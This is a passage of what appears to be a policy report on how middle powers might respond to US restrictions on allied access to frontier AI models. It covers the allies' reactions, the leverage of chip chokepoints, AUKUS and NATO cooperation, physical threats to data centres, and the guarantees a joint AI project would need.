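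**Canada** responded more mildly. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, connect these remarks with his existing goal of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade.

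Besides making its private request, Britain publicly called for more AI of its own. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the country's defence now depended on its AI capability. The government had already set up a £500 million fund for British developers, equal to 0.1% of Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier project.

**Japan** tried to keep its existing arrangement. Katayama said on 16 June that she believed Japan's access remained as promised but was checking whether it worked in practice, according to FXStreet's *Japan FM Katayama* (2026). Eight days later, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she described a meeting with an executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, about a forthcoming AI product that finds and repairs software flaws. Japan was looking for a second supplier in the United States. A second American supplier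 protects Japan against trouble at one company, but not against another order from Washington.

**South Korea** lost its access after less than two weeks. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) lists Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the state internet security agency among the organisations affected. The president's Office of National Security coordinated the response, which shows that Seoul treated it as more than a commercial dispute. On 18 June the deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country's own technology was "more important than ever" as he presented a new list of 55 strategic technologies, according to Korea Economic Daily's *South Korea Recasts Strategic Technology Priorities*. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, advised the government to use the country's strength in chips to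 become a trusted partner. He thought South Korea's national model project would struggle to replace the leading models.

Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own AI models or would face "digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Groothuis doesn't speak for the Dutch government, whose view matters more because it licenses exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

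The European Commission objected that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, but it still joined Pax Silica in late June. On 1 July its spokesman said that it wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic and was using a specialised OpenAI model in the meantime (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has reason to say this because it sells an alternative to American models, but most of these governments' behaviour fits the description.

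### A higher price and less trust

Pressure from a protector affects an ally's decision in two opposite ways. It makes defiance look riskier, which in the decision model raises d, the chance of losing the security guarantee by joining a project. It also makes the protector's supplies look less dependable, which lowers r, the chance that the supply of AI continues.

The moderately threatened state with a reliable supplier stays out because it expects to gain 3 and lose 7. If a cut-off persuades it to lower r from 0.9 to 0.7, its expected gain rises to 9 and it joins. But if the same display of power also persuades it that joining carries an 8% risk of losing the guarantee instead of 5%, its expected loss rises to 10 and it stays out. At an 8% risk, the gravely threatened state, whose guarantee is worth 300, expects to lose 26 and would join only if r fell below about 0.13.

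How far r falls is open to argument. If access were interrupted for 19 days once a year, an ally would still have the best public models about 95% of the time and slightly older ones for the rest, so the June 2026 interruption would hardly change the case for importing. A government that sees it as a sign of a longer cut-off to come, at a time when the models matter more, would lower r much further. Ratcliffe encouraged that view on the day the controls ended, when he compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

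Trust in the United States was already low before the June cut-off. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll, based on interviews from late 2025 and published in January 2026, only about one in six respondents across the EU countries surveyed called the United States an ally, and about one in five called it a rival or an enemy. The pollsters asked about the relationship in general, not about whether American forces would defend Europe, so the answers are only a rough guide to trust in the security guarantee.

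A distrustful public gives leaders room to criticise Washington, as French politicians of all parties did in June, but it doesn't replace American troops. So far allied governments have spent more on their own AI, and seven European states have started a shared laboratory, without giving up anything Washington supplies. They seem to have lowered r somewhat and left d about the same.

### The counter-threat

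Leicht thinks a joint project on the scale he describes could not survive without what he calls a coercion shield. Its members would threaten to stop supplying what American firms need to make chips if the United States stopped selling chips to the project. He sees two advantages over earlier talk of using Europe's chipmaking machines as a weapon. The whole coalition would back the threat, and it would be aimed at Nvidia as much as at the government, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby Washington to allow the sales. The demand is also modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling.

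| What the coalition would withhold | Who would have to agree | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced chipmaking machines, which only ASML makes | The Netherlands, or an EU majority | The machines contain American-made parts |
| Memory chips for AI processors | South Korea | Depends on American troops; the American firm Micron is a rival supplier |
| Coating machines and specialised chemicals | Japan | Depends on American troops |

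Two of the three rows need governments that Leicht doubts would join, so the threat depends mainly on the Dutch machines. Under an EU law in force since December 2023, member states can vote by majority to restrict exports in response to economic coercion, so the Dutch government could not block the measure alone. But the investigation and vote can take about six months, and a chip ban would hurt the project as soon as a delivery was missed.

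Stopping sales of ASML's machines would also take time to have an effect. Chipmakers would keep using the ones they have, so output would grow more slowly for a year or two before anyone ran short. ASML could do damage sooner by refusing to service installed machines. Either step would first hurt TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and Taiwan's government needs American protection more than almost any other. The United States could also retaliate against ASML, which builds the light sources for its best machines in California.

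Past attempts to use such chokepoints have had mixed results. guywj argues that ASML has brought the Netherlands almost no bargaining power and much extra pressure, because the United States can escalate in security, finance and trade. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely at American urging. China, which has no American security guarantee to lose, announced sweeping controls on rare earth minerals in October 2025. Within weeks, the United States had cut some tariffs and suspended a new export rule in return for a one-year delay. The Greenland dispute is more encouraging for allies. European governments discussed joint retaliation, and Trump withdrew his tariff threat four days after making it, although falling share prices may have influenced him too.

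Pooling does little to strengthen the ASML threat, since ASML already has a monopoly. A coalition helps the Netherlands only if the other members accept their share of the punishment. A sketch by the investor Judith Dada, which guywj repeats, also lists Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent as assets to pool. None of these would be easy to withhold at short notice, and a government can't forbid its engineers to take jobs in California.

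This protection also weakens as the project succeeds. Leicht assumes that American officials will tolerate a European effort they expect to fail rather than risk their own chip supply. He also expects intelligence agencies to press for a ban once the project starts to look dangerous, and Washington might then accept a chip shortage to stop it. By then, however, the project would have many of its chips, so it is probably most exposed in the middle, when it is good enough to cause alarm but still waiting for most of its hardware.

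Leicht concedes that the coalition would be using the chokepoints, its best bargaining assets, to protect the project, when it could have used them to secure access to American models. guywj would seek access first, arguing that little would be lost by trying and that the attempt would show whether the members stay together under pressure. If the Dutch or the Koreans accepted a separate American offer at that stage, the others would find out before committing $500 billion.

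## How existing alliances help states work together on AI

Washington has leverage over its allies partly because they already cooperate so closely, but that cooperation also makes new joint projects easier to start. Allies have usually agreed on who may see classified material, how weapons technology can cross their borders and which technical formats their forces use. States without these arrangements would have to negotiate them before their engineers could share anything sensitive.

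### What allies have already built

Even a civilian AI project would have secrets. Anyone who stole its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without having paid to develop it, so the members would want their intelligence agencies to warn the project about attempted thefts.

Governments share classified information under security agreements, in which each side promises to protect the other's material and not to pass it to a third country without permission. NATO and the EU each have common rules for their members. Five Eyes, a closer intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, grew out of a British-American agreement of 1946. Ten states with no such rules in common would need 45 separate agreements to link every pair, or one treaty acceptable to all ten.

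The promise about third countries also limits what allies can bring to a project that excludes the United States. If Australia and Canada joined such a project with several European states, they couldn't pass on an American warning about hackers unless Washington agreed.

Security clearances are harder to share than documents. A clearance means that one government has checked a person's background and trusts them with secrets, but other governments have reason to be wary of relying on those checks. American officials let Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, into Los Alamos on Britain's assurance that he was reliable. Some allies have only recently begun vetting people for this kind of work. Japan, for example, had no clearance system for economic and technological secrets until May 2025.

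Problems with security clearances persist even in AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald complained that experts who go abroad to support an AUKUS partner can lose their clearance and have to apply again when they return. In April, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) gave the British government six months to produce a plan for recognising clearances across the three countries. When an MP asked about progress in June, Jarvis (2026), the defence secretary, replied only that a full response would follow "in due course". A joint AI laboratory could avoid the problem by working at one site and letting the host government vet everyone, though the host could then exclude any member's staff.

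Common military standards let one country's equipment work with another's. They would help allies use a shared model in their armed forces, but would do little to help them train it, because AI developers everywhere already use much the same chips and software.

Precedent and personal contacts are less visible but save a lot of time. When a foreign government asks to buy sensitive American military technology, an official first checks whether the United States has shared something similar with that country before. One official estimated that more than 70% of these cases continue earlier sales and go through on that basis, according to *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Contacts lapse if nobody maintains them. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral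 evidence*, 2025) that all three governments had lost knowledge of the programme as administrations changed and key officials left.

In the decision model, these arrangements lower c, the cost of taking part, and raise p, the chance of success, but only for projects among countries that already have them. Most middle powers have more such arrangements with the United States than with any other country.

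### The AUKUS licence exemption

An American company normally needs a State Department licence to send defence technology abroad, including technical drawings and advice. The AUKUS governments wanted to remove that requirement among themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), a law for the 2024 fiscal year required the president to exempt most commercial defence trade with Australia and Britain once he had certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that both countries qualified, and published the new rules that month.

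That was nearly three years after the AUKUS announcement, even though the United States had had defence trade treaties with both countries for more than a decade. A group of middle powers starting from nothing would probably take longer.

The exemption comes with conditions that the United States can enforce. Canada has had a similar exemption for much longer, and Washington cut it back in 1999 after American defence goods left Canada without permission. It restored most of the privileges in 2001, after Canada tightened its controls. Canadian recipients still need American approval before passing exempted items to another country, even for a joint project with Europeans.

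The AUKUS exemption also covers less than its description as a "licence-free environment" implies. It doesn't apply to government-to-government sales, which have made up most American defence sales to Australia. It also still excludes a list of technologies. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, reported worries in all three countries that the list would exclude many of the technologies AUKUS was meant to develop. Defence ministers promised in May 2026 to narrow it, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore*.

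Some companies have kept applying for licences they may not need. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters to encourage the use of exemptions, but the letters changed no rules. In *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), the Australian Department of Defence and the Pentagon ask firms to stop "defaulting to licence applications".

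None of this protected the allies' access to commercial AI, because the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models came from the Commerce Department, not the State Department.

### AUKUS trials since 2023

Pillar I of AUKUS will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI and autonomy, and has led to many trials.

| Date | Place | What the partners tried |
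|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Upavon, England | Exchanging AI models and retraining them in flight, on drones doing reconnaissance |
| Late 2023 | American patrol aircraft | Using British algorithms to process the aircraft's data |
| October 2024 | Australian and American coasts | Controlling each other's uncrewed vessels from the far side of the Pacific |
| July 2025 | Australia | Detecting submarines with jointly developed algorithms; using drones against a mock landing |
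| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Flying drone swarms and sharing their data through one command hub |
| October 2026 | Off southern California | Operating autonomous and crewed systems together |

The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called the Upavon flight the first use of AI developed by all three countries on their autonomous systems. In a later trial, which the UK government described as the first of its kind in a real-time military environment, AI-equipped drones helped a human operator find and destroy ground targets. In the latest demonstration, the AUKUS partners tested autonomous maritime systems off California (Singsit, 2026).

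The submarine-detecting algorithms have come closest to regular use. They analyse sounds from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that patrol aircraft drop to listen for submarines. Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, supplied algorithms for American aircraft in 2023. By July 2025 an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft was using a jointly developed set during an exercise. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms let forces find submarines faster than human operators could alone.

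Britain helped develop the algorithms but had not yet flown them on its own P-8 aircraft by June 2026. In *Boeing P-8*, an answer to an MP, defence minister Pollard (2026) said the air force planned to use them "in the future" and was meanwhile learning from its partners' data and experience.

The sonobuoy work counts as joint development, but of narrow AI that recognises certain sounds. The drone trials also used modest software. On Salisbury Plain, the swarm flew to an area and divided it up for searching, using what an Australian soldier described to the Australian Department of Defence (2026) as "a pretty simple AI software". The formal agreement behind much of this work doesn't mention general-purpose models. Pollard (2026) writes in *AUKUS* that the agreement covers developing and integrating autonomous systems, checking that they are dependable, and making the three countries' systems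 work together.

### Why so few trials led to equipment

Healey, then British defence secretary, admitted in May 2026 that on AUKUS "we have talked too much and delivered too little" (quoted in Baird Maritime's *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability*). The House of Commons Defence Committee says in *AUKUS*, the announcement of its April report, that Pillar II will find it hard to restore its credibility.

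Lovegrove blamed a lack of focus, as Pillar II had too many projects and too little money for each. One MP compared it to a farmers' market. Lovegrove thought a good project had to be advanced and useful to all three countries, and that each country had to be able to contribute technically and be willing to pay. He found few projects that met every condition. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4* notes that the Australian government's ten-year investment plan didn't specify how much it would spend on Pillar II, which had eight working groups.

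By November 2025 Britain and Australia had agreed on a short list of about four areas, but, as Lovegrove said several times, they had to wait for the Pentagon to finish its own review of AUKUS before they could start. The three partners depend on one another's approval, but the delay came from the United States, which needs the other two least.

The AUKUS partners announced their first "signature project" in May 2026, to develop payloads such as sensors and weapons for underwater drones. Deliveries are due to begin in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project* reports that each country will first develop its own payloads for its own drones, and that joint development and production will come later.

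In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros warns that successful experiments don't by themselves give the armed forces new equipment. Barros wants the partners to start from a shared military problem and measure the time from an agreed need to first use. The governments tend to count demonstrations, which makes Pillar II look more productive than it has been.

Other countries have shown interest, and Japan took part in one of the 2025 underwater trials. Lovegrove saw the appeal of Japanese, French or South Korean technology, but said that developing anything with even one partner is difficult. The Defence Committee wants plans for new members paused until the three current members have made tangible progress. Three old allies with a common language are finding joint development hard, and ten middle powers would find it harder unless they gave one organisation a budget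 and the authority to make decisions.

### NATO: small grants and an American product

NATO's 32 members have supported AI mainly by helping start-ups and buying finished software. In 2021, NATO leaders agreed to create the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which runs competitions for companies working on set problems, gives the winners grants and connects them with mentors and test centres across the alliance. In late 2023 it chose its first 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants. Each could receive €100,000 at first and up to €300,000 more if it reached a second stage.

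DIANA's first round of grants came to about €4.4 million, a small fraction of the cost of one frontier training run, but DIANA isn't meant to fund such runs. The companies it funds keep their technology, and each ally decides whether to buy it. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* contrasts DIANA's broad support for innovation with a proposed British-Canadian fund that would pay only for systems ready to deploy.

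NATO's largest step in using AI came in March 2025, when it bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational command in Belgium. The software combines reports from many sources, helps staff identify targets and supports planning. NATO said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from when it set out what it needed.

Thirty-two states bought an AI system in six months, while three took nearly five years to announce their first signature project. Buying a finished product avoids most of the hard questions, such as who does the work, who owns the result and who may see the design. But the purchase did not give NATO members outside the United States the ability to build such a system, and it left them dependent on an American company. France said it was reducing this kind of dependence when its domestic intelligence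 agency replaced Palantir.

### Five Eyes and the testing partnerships

Testing is the form of cooperation that has brought states closest to frontier models. The AI Security Institute, part of the British technology ministry, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos in simulated cyberattacks and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries then wanted to learn from the institute.

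They had few other ways to find out. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), Anthropic had given Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations, while most governments and central banks had no access. Anthropic itself decided who got access. Britain got it partly because it had built an institute whose tests were useful to the developers, and an alliance alone would not have been enough.

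This access depends on the companies' goodwill. The Next Web later relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had skipped the British institute's tests before releasing Mythos 5.1. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 did not need the developer's permission, because anyone can test an open model.

Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on AI security in October 2026. They had first agreed to work together on the science of AI safety in May 2024. The new text, published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, has three parts:

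- developing AI security standards that work in both countries
- sharing more information, with sensitive reports going through "appropriate Five Eyes channels"
- regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and ways to evaluate models.

Britain and Canada will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They didn't have to design a secure way of sending each other secret reports about AI, because they use the Five Eyes channels they have had for decades. Five Eyes members had also jointly called on organisations in June 2026 to act on the cyber risks from AI.

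The partnership doesn't mention shared compute or a shared model. In the RUSI article, Broderick McDonald and two co-authors propose that the two countries go further, with joint purchasing, shared military test sites and a fund for defence AI. But they oppose competing with the superpowers to build more general systems, because they think a model close to the best is good enough for most uses if a country applies it well.

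### Why none of them trained a frontier model

No AUKUS, NATO or Five Eyes project has trained a frontier model, and neither has any of the testing partnerships. The sonobuoy algorithms come closest to joint training, but they differ from a frontier model in scale, purpose and cost. The allies have worked together on testing, standards, data and specific military uses. Several explanations fit this record, and they have different implications for a joint project.

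The United States can share its submarine data through AUKUS because its navy collected that data, but companies own the weights of leading models such as Claude and GPT. Even the American government has had to ask for early access. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to voluntarily let federal agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Washington can use export controls to stop a company from serving foreigners, but not to make it share its methods with them.

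American caution about sharing technology would slow a joint project even if the companies agreed. GAO found that any one of the relevant reviewers can reject a request by objecting, and that the few badly delayed cases tend to involve cutting-edge technology. A request for something the United States has never shared with anyone would have no precedent to speed it up. State Department officials told GAO that hurrying these reviews could be dangerous because it is hard to do without weakening them. The Pentagon is simplifying the process and had finished 26 of 33 planned reforms by May 2026.

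The United States is generally willing to cooperate with other states. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) counts 303 arrangements on acquiring military equipment that the Pentagon made with foreign partners between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years. But it lacks a reason to pool resources on frontier AI. Britain and Australia have their own recordings of submarines, which improve the shared algorithms, but American AI companies already have most of the world's compute and employ many of the best foreign researchers. Lovegrove agreed with an MP that new members of Pillar II should bring an important technical contribution, not just money. Most middle powers would fail that test for a frontier model, although Dutch or South Korean chip technology might pass.

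The purpose of a military alliance also affects which AI systems its members build together. The Australian Department of Defence says Pillar II concentrates on "near-term warfighting objectives". A small model that recognises submarines serves those objectives better than a general model that takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build. Defence ministries also run most of these programmes, and few of them could pay for a civilian model from their own budgets.

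No government seems to have publicly proposed building a frontier model through AUKUS, NATO or Five Eyes. The record therefore covers only what allies have asked for and received, and doesn't show that Washington has refused to build such a model with them. This record is also weak evidence about a project among middle powers, which would own their model from the start and wouldn't need American approval to share it among themselves.

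Allied cooperation can also make such a project less likely by giving governments more to lose. Britain's institute has access to American models that most countries' experts can't see, and Britain also wants to protect its intelligence links and its exemption from arms licences. When Kendall announced in April that Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security, she added that nobody should take this as weakening its "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Her announcement was about sharing advice on testing, which threatens no American company. A British minister would find it much harder to justify to Washington a project to build a rival to those companies' models.

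## The guarantees a shared AI project would need

Defence treaties protect territory, but a joint AI project would also depend on things that no alliance treaty mentions, such as model weights, which a thief could copy, and regular deliveries of foreign chips. Before committing billions of dollars, a government would want to know who had promised to protect the weights and the chip supply, and whether those promises were credible.

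### Four dangers to the project

The easiest way to harm the project would be to steal its model. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 should stop determined states. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had yet reached even level 3. He expects the top levels to involve intrusive vetting, cramped, windowless rooms and bans on personal devices, and thinks they would slow research and drive staff away. Many government sites also admit only citizens of the host country, a rule that a laboratory with ten member countries could not apply.

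An intruder could also sabotage the training run. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A model trained for months on altered data might perform badly without anyone learning why.

The project's data centres would also be vulnerable to military attack. If its suppliers stopped delivering chips, the project would fall further behind its rivals every year.

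These dangers lower p, the chance of success in the decision model. A 50% chance that an attack or a cut-off would end the project would be enough to keep the moderately threatened state with an unreliable AI supplier from joining.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A drone that landed near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it too, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

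Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region at once. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages at banks and payment services. Later that month Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again, and the company warned customers that repairs would take a long time.

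Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the data centres because the sites supported American military and intelligence networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain*. An Iranian news agency also published a list of possible targets that included the Gulf offices of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*.

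Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The services that failed were mostly ordinary cloud computing and storage, and nobody has suggested that Iran wanted to interrupt the training of a model. But the strikes show that drones can disable a modern data centre, and that a government at war may treat one as a target if its enemy's armed forces use it. A data centre running a shared model could be treated the same way once the project's members adopted the model for their armed forces.

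American protection did not prevent the attack. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet, and the UAE is a Major Defense Partner. Iran cited their close ties to the American military as its reason for attacking.

A joint project could reduce the damage from a strike by spreading its chips over several countries, but this would slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Keeping copies of the weights in several places would be much cheaper. The project would then lose hardware and time in a strike, but not the model, though each copy would give thieves another place to steal it from.

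### Would rivals sabotage a project that was succeeding?

Iran wasn't trying to hold back anyone's AI, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will acquire that motive too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. Its argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

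A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. The rivals wouldn't trust a promise to use it peacefully. They would be most alarmed when AI systems began designing their successors without human researchers, because a small lead could then become unbeatable. So they would try to stop the project before then, perhaps by secretly sabotaging its training runs and, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each state would hold back because it expected the others to block any attempt at dominance.

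Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage is currently practical because big data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Critics have attacked nearly every step:

- **Dominance.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions whether any state could pull far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.
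- **Means.** Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.
- **Nerve.** Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless.
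- **Visibility.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.
- **Speed.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from an American institute that wants governments to stop work on superintelligence, raises the possibility that AI could improve itself too quickly for rivals to react.

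Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give rivals months or years to react, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their strategy. They want states to agree on inspections and to signal in advance which steps would provoke sabotage. Rendall and colleagues qualify their doubts by acknowledging that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

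This debate is mostly about the United States and China, and some of the objections are weaker for a project among middle powers. Most of its members would have no nuclear weapons, so an attacker would have less to fear. The project would also be easy to watch, because several parliaments would vote on its budget. But rivals would have little reason to bomb a laboratory that trailed American and Chinese companies, since an attack meant to prevent dominance would target the leader.

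The risk would grow as the project caught up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could no longer disrupt its rivals' work or steal their models. Several likely European members are within easy range of Russian missiles. Better computer security wouldn't necessarily help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if other kinds of sabotage became very hard, a rival determined to stop the project would have only missiles left.

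### Four promises and what would make them believable

| Promise | Who could give it | When it would apply | What would make it believable |
|---|---|---|---|
| To defend the project | The host's allies in NATO or the EU; the United States | After an armed attack or a very destructive cyberattack | Allied troops and staff near the site |
| Not to attack or coerce it | The United States, China and Russia | All the time, including during unrelated disputes | Inspections, and a penalty for breaking it |
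| To keep supplying it | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and their companies | On each delivery date | Early delivery, and compensation for delays |
| To share its results | The host and the other members | When a model finishes training | Copies in each member's hands |

In the decision model, promises of defence and supply raise p, the project's chance of success, and a promise not to coerce members lowers d, the chance of losing the security guarantee by joining. The promise to share results protects V, the value of having frontier AI. If a member thought there was an even chance that the host would keep the model for itself, V would halve, which would discourage the member as much as halving p.

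**Not to attack or coerce.** Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He admits that they trust each other too little for words alone to work, and sees the pledges as a base for further measures, such as greater openness about their intentions. A group of middle powers could ask both countries for the same pledge. They would need more from Washington, because the United States is much more likely to pressure them with tariffs or by withholding intelligence than to bomb them. A promise that covered those measures would restrict American policy in many unrelated disputes, so it is hard to imagine a president signing it.

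Forethought suggests that the United States could build its superintelligence to refuse to attack middle powers. That restriction could outlast a change of president, but allies would have to check how Americans had trained the model and that nobody had trained a second one without it.

Some safety campaigners want governments to permit attacks on certain AI projects rather than guarantee their security. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that would allow states to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. If the major powers adopted it, they would regard a middle-power project that pushed far enough beyond the frontier as a lawful target.

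*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* summarises his advice on securing a continued supply of AI models. He suggests that middle powers make deals with American companies instead of the US government. A middle power would build data centres quickly and offer the companies capacity to run their models. In return, the companies would sell there any model they sell in the United States. He thinks agreements with Washington collapse too easily in unrelated quarrels, whereas a company with valuable contracts abroad would lobby against cutting off supply.

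That may shorten an interruption, but it can't prevent one. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours, although it disputed the reason. The supplier could also degrade a service without cutting it off. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", such as slower responses or a quietly weakened model, which the supplier could plausibly deny. A contract would need to set a standard of service that customers could measure.

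Chips are a little easier to guarantee, because they stay with the buyer after delivery. A project could insist on having most of its chips before it spent heavily on anything else, or on payments from the supplier's government if a licence were delayed. But chips become outdated quickly, and each new generation would need a new guarantee.

Members should guarantee that they will share the project's results before they know which of them could refuse. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this point to the United States and China in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything, since the first fifth matters much more than the last. For example, if the value of a share rises with its square root and having everything is worth 1, the guaranteed 20%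 is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. The two sides need to agree in advance because once one has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

The same would be true of whoever hosts a shared project. Britain was excluded from atomic research in 1946, after the work had succeeded. Members would be best protected if each received the weights as soon as they existed, along with the code and data needed to train the next model. Otherwise they could end up like India with its French Rafale fighters. Gupta reports that France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French authorisation to integrate its own weapons.

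### NATO, the EU and France's nuclear weapons

Who would defend the project depends on where it is. NATO's Article 5 covers members' territory in Europe and North America, so it would clearly apply to a missile strike on a data centre in Germany or Canada, but not to one in Australia or the Gulf.

It is less clear whether NATO's guarantee covers cyberattacks. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and in 2021 that a series of smaller ones might add up to an armed attack. The allies decide case by case and have never invoked the article over a cyberattack. Albania considered it in 2022, after Iranian hackers disabled government services, but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. If hackers ruined a training run, nobody would die, and proving who did it could take months. Stealing a model's weights would be espionage, which states don't usually treat as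 an armed attack.

Article 5 would also offer little protection if the United States, the alliance's strongest member, were the one threatening the project.

The EU has its own defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union. If a member suffers armed aggression on its territory, the others must give "aid and assistance by all the means in their power". This sounds firmer than NATO's Article 5, under which each ally takes the action it considers necessary, and it would apply whoever the aggressor was. But the EU has no military command to carry it out, and the clause allows for the defence policies of neutral members such as Ireland and Austria. France is the only country to have invoked it, after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. Other governments then offered help individually, and Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate for operations against Islamic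 State.

The clause doesn't apply to tariffs or a chip ban, for which the EU has a separate law on economic coercion. It also excludes some of the countries a project would most want. Of the states Leicht expects at the core, most of the EU members have both guarantees, Canada has only NATO's, and Australia has neither.

France could add nuclear deterrence to the project's guarantees. In 2020 President Macron said that France's vital interests, which its nuclear weapons protect, had a European dimension. In July 2025 France and Britain declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. In March 2026 Macron said that France could temporarily station nuclear-capable aircraft in allied countries. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

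A nuclear threat might discourage Russia from bombing a shared data centre in Poland, particularly if French aircraft were nearby. It would not deter hackers, because nobody would believe that France would start a nuclear war over a sabotaged training run. Belfield doubted in 2024 that Britain or France would expand their nuclear umbrellas to cover East Asian allies if the United States withdrew its support. Macron has since made his offer only to Europeans, so Japan and South Korea still have no substitute for American protection.

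The safest place in the EU for the project would be France, where an attack on the site would be an attack on a nuclear power. But the other members would give up some control. French police and intelligence services would guard the site and decide who could enter, and a future French president could close it to foreigners. In a similar move in 1958, Charles de Gaulle ended France's secret nuclear project with West Germany and Italy.

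### Protection or control

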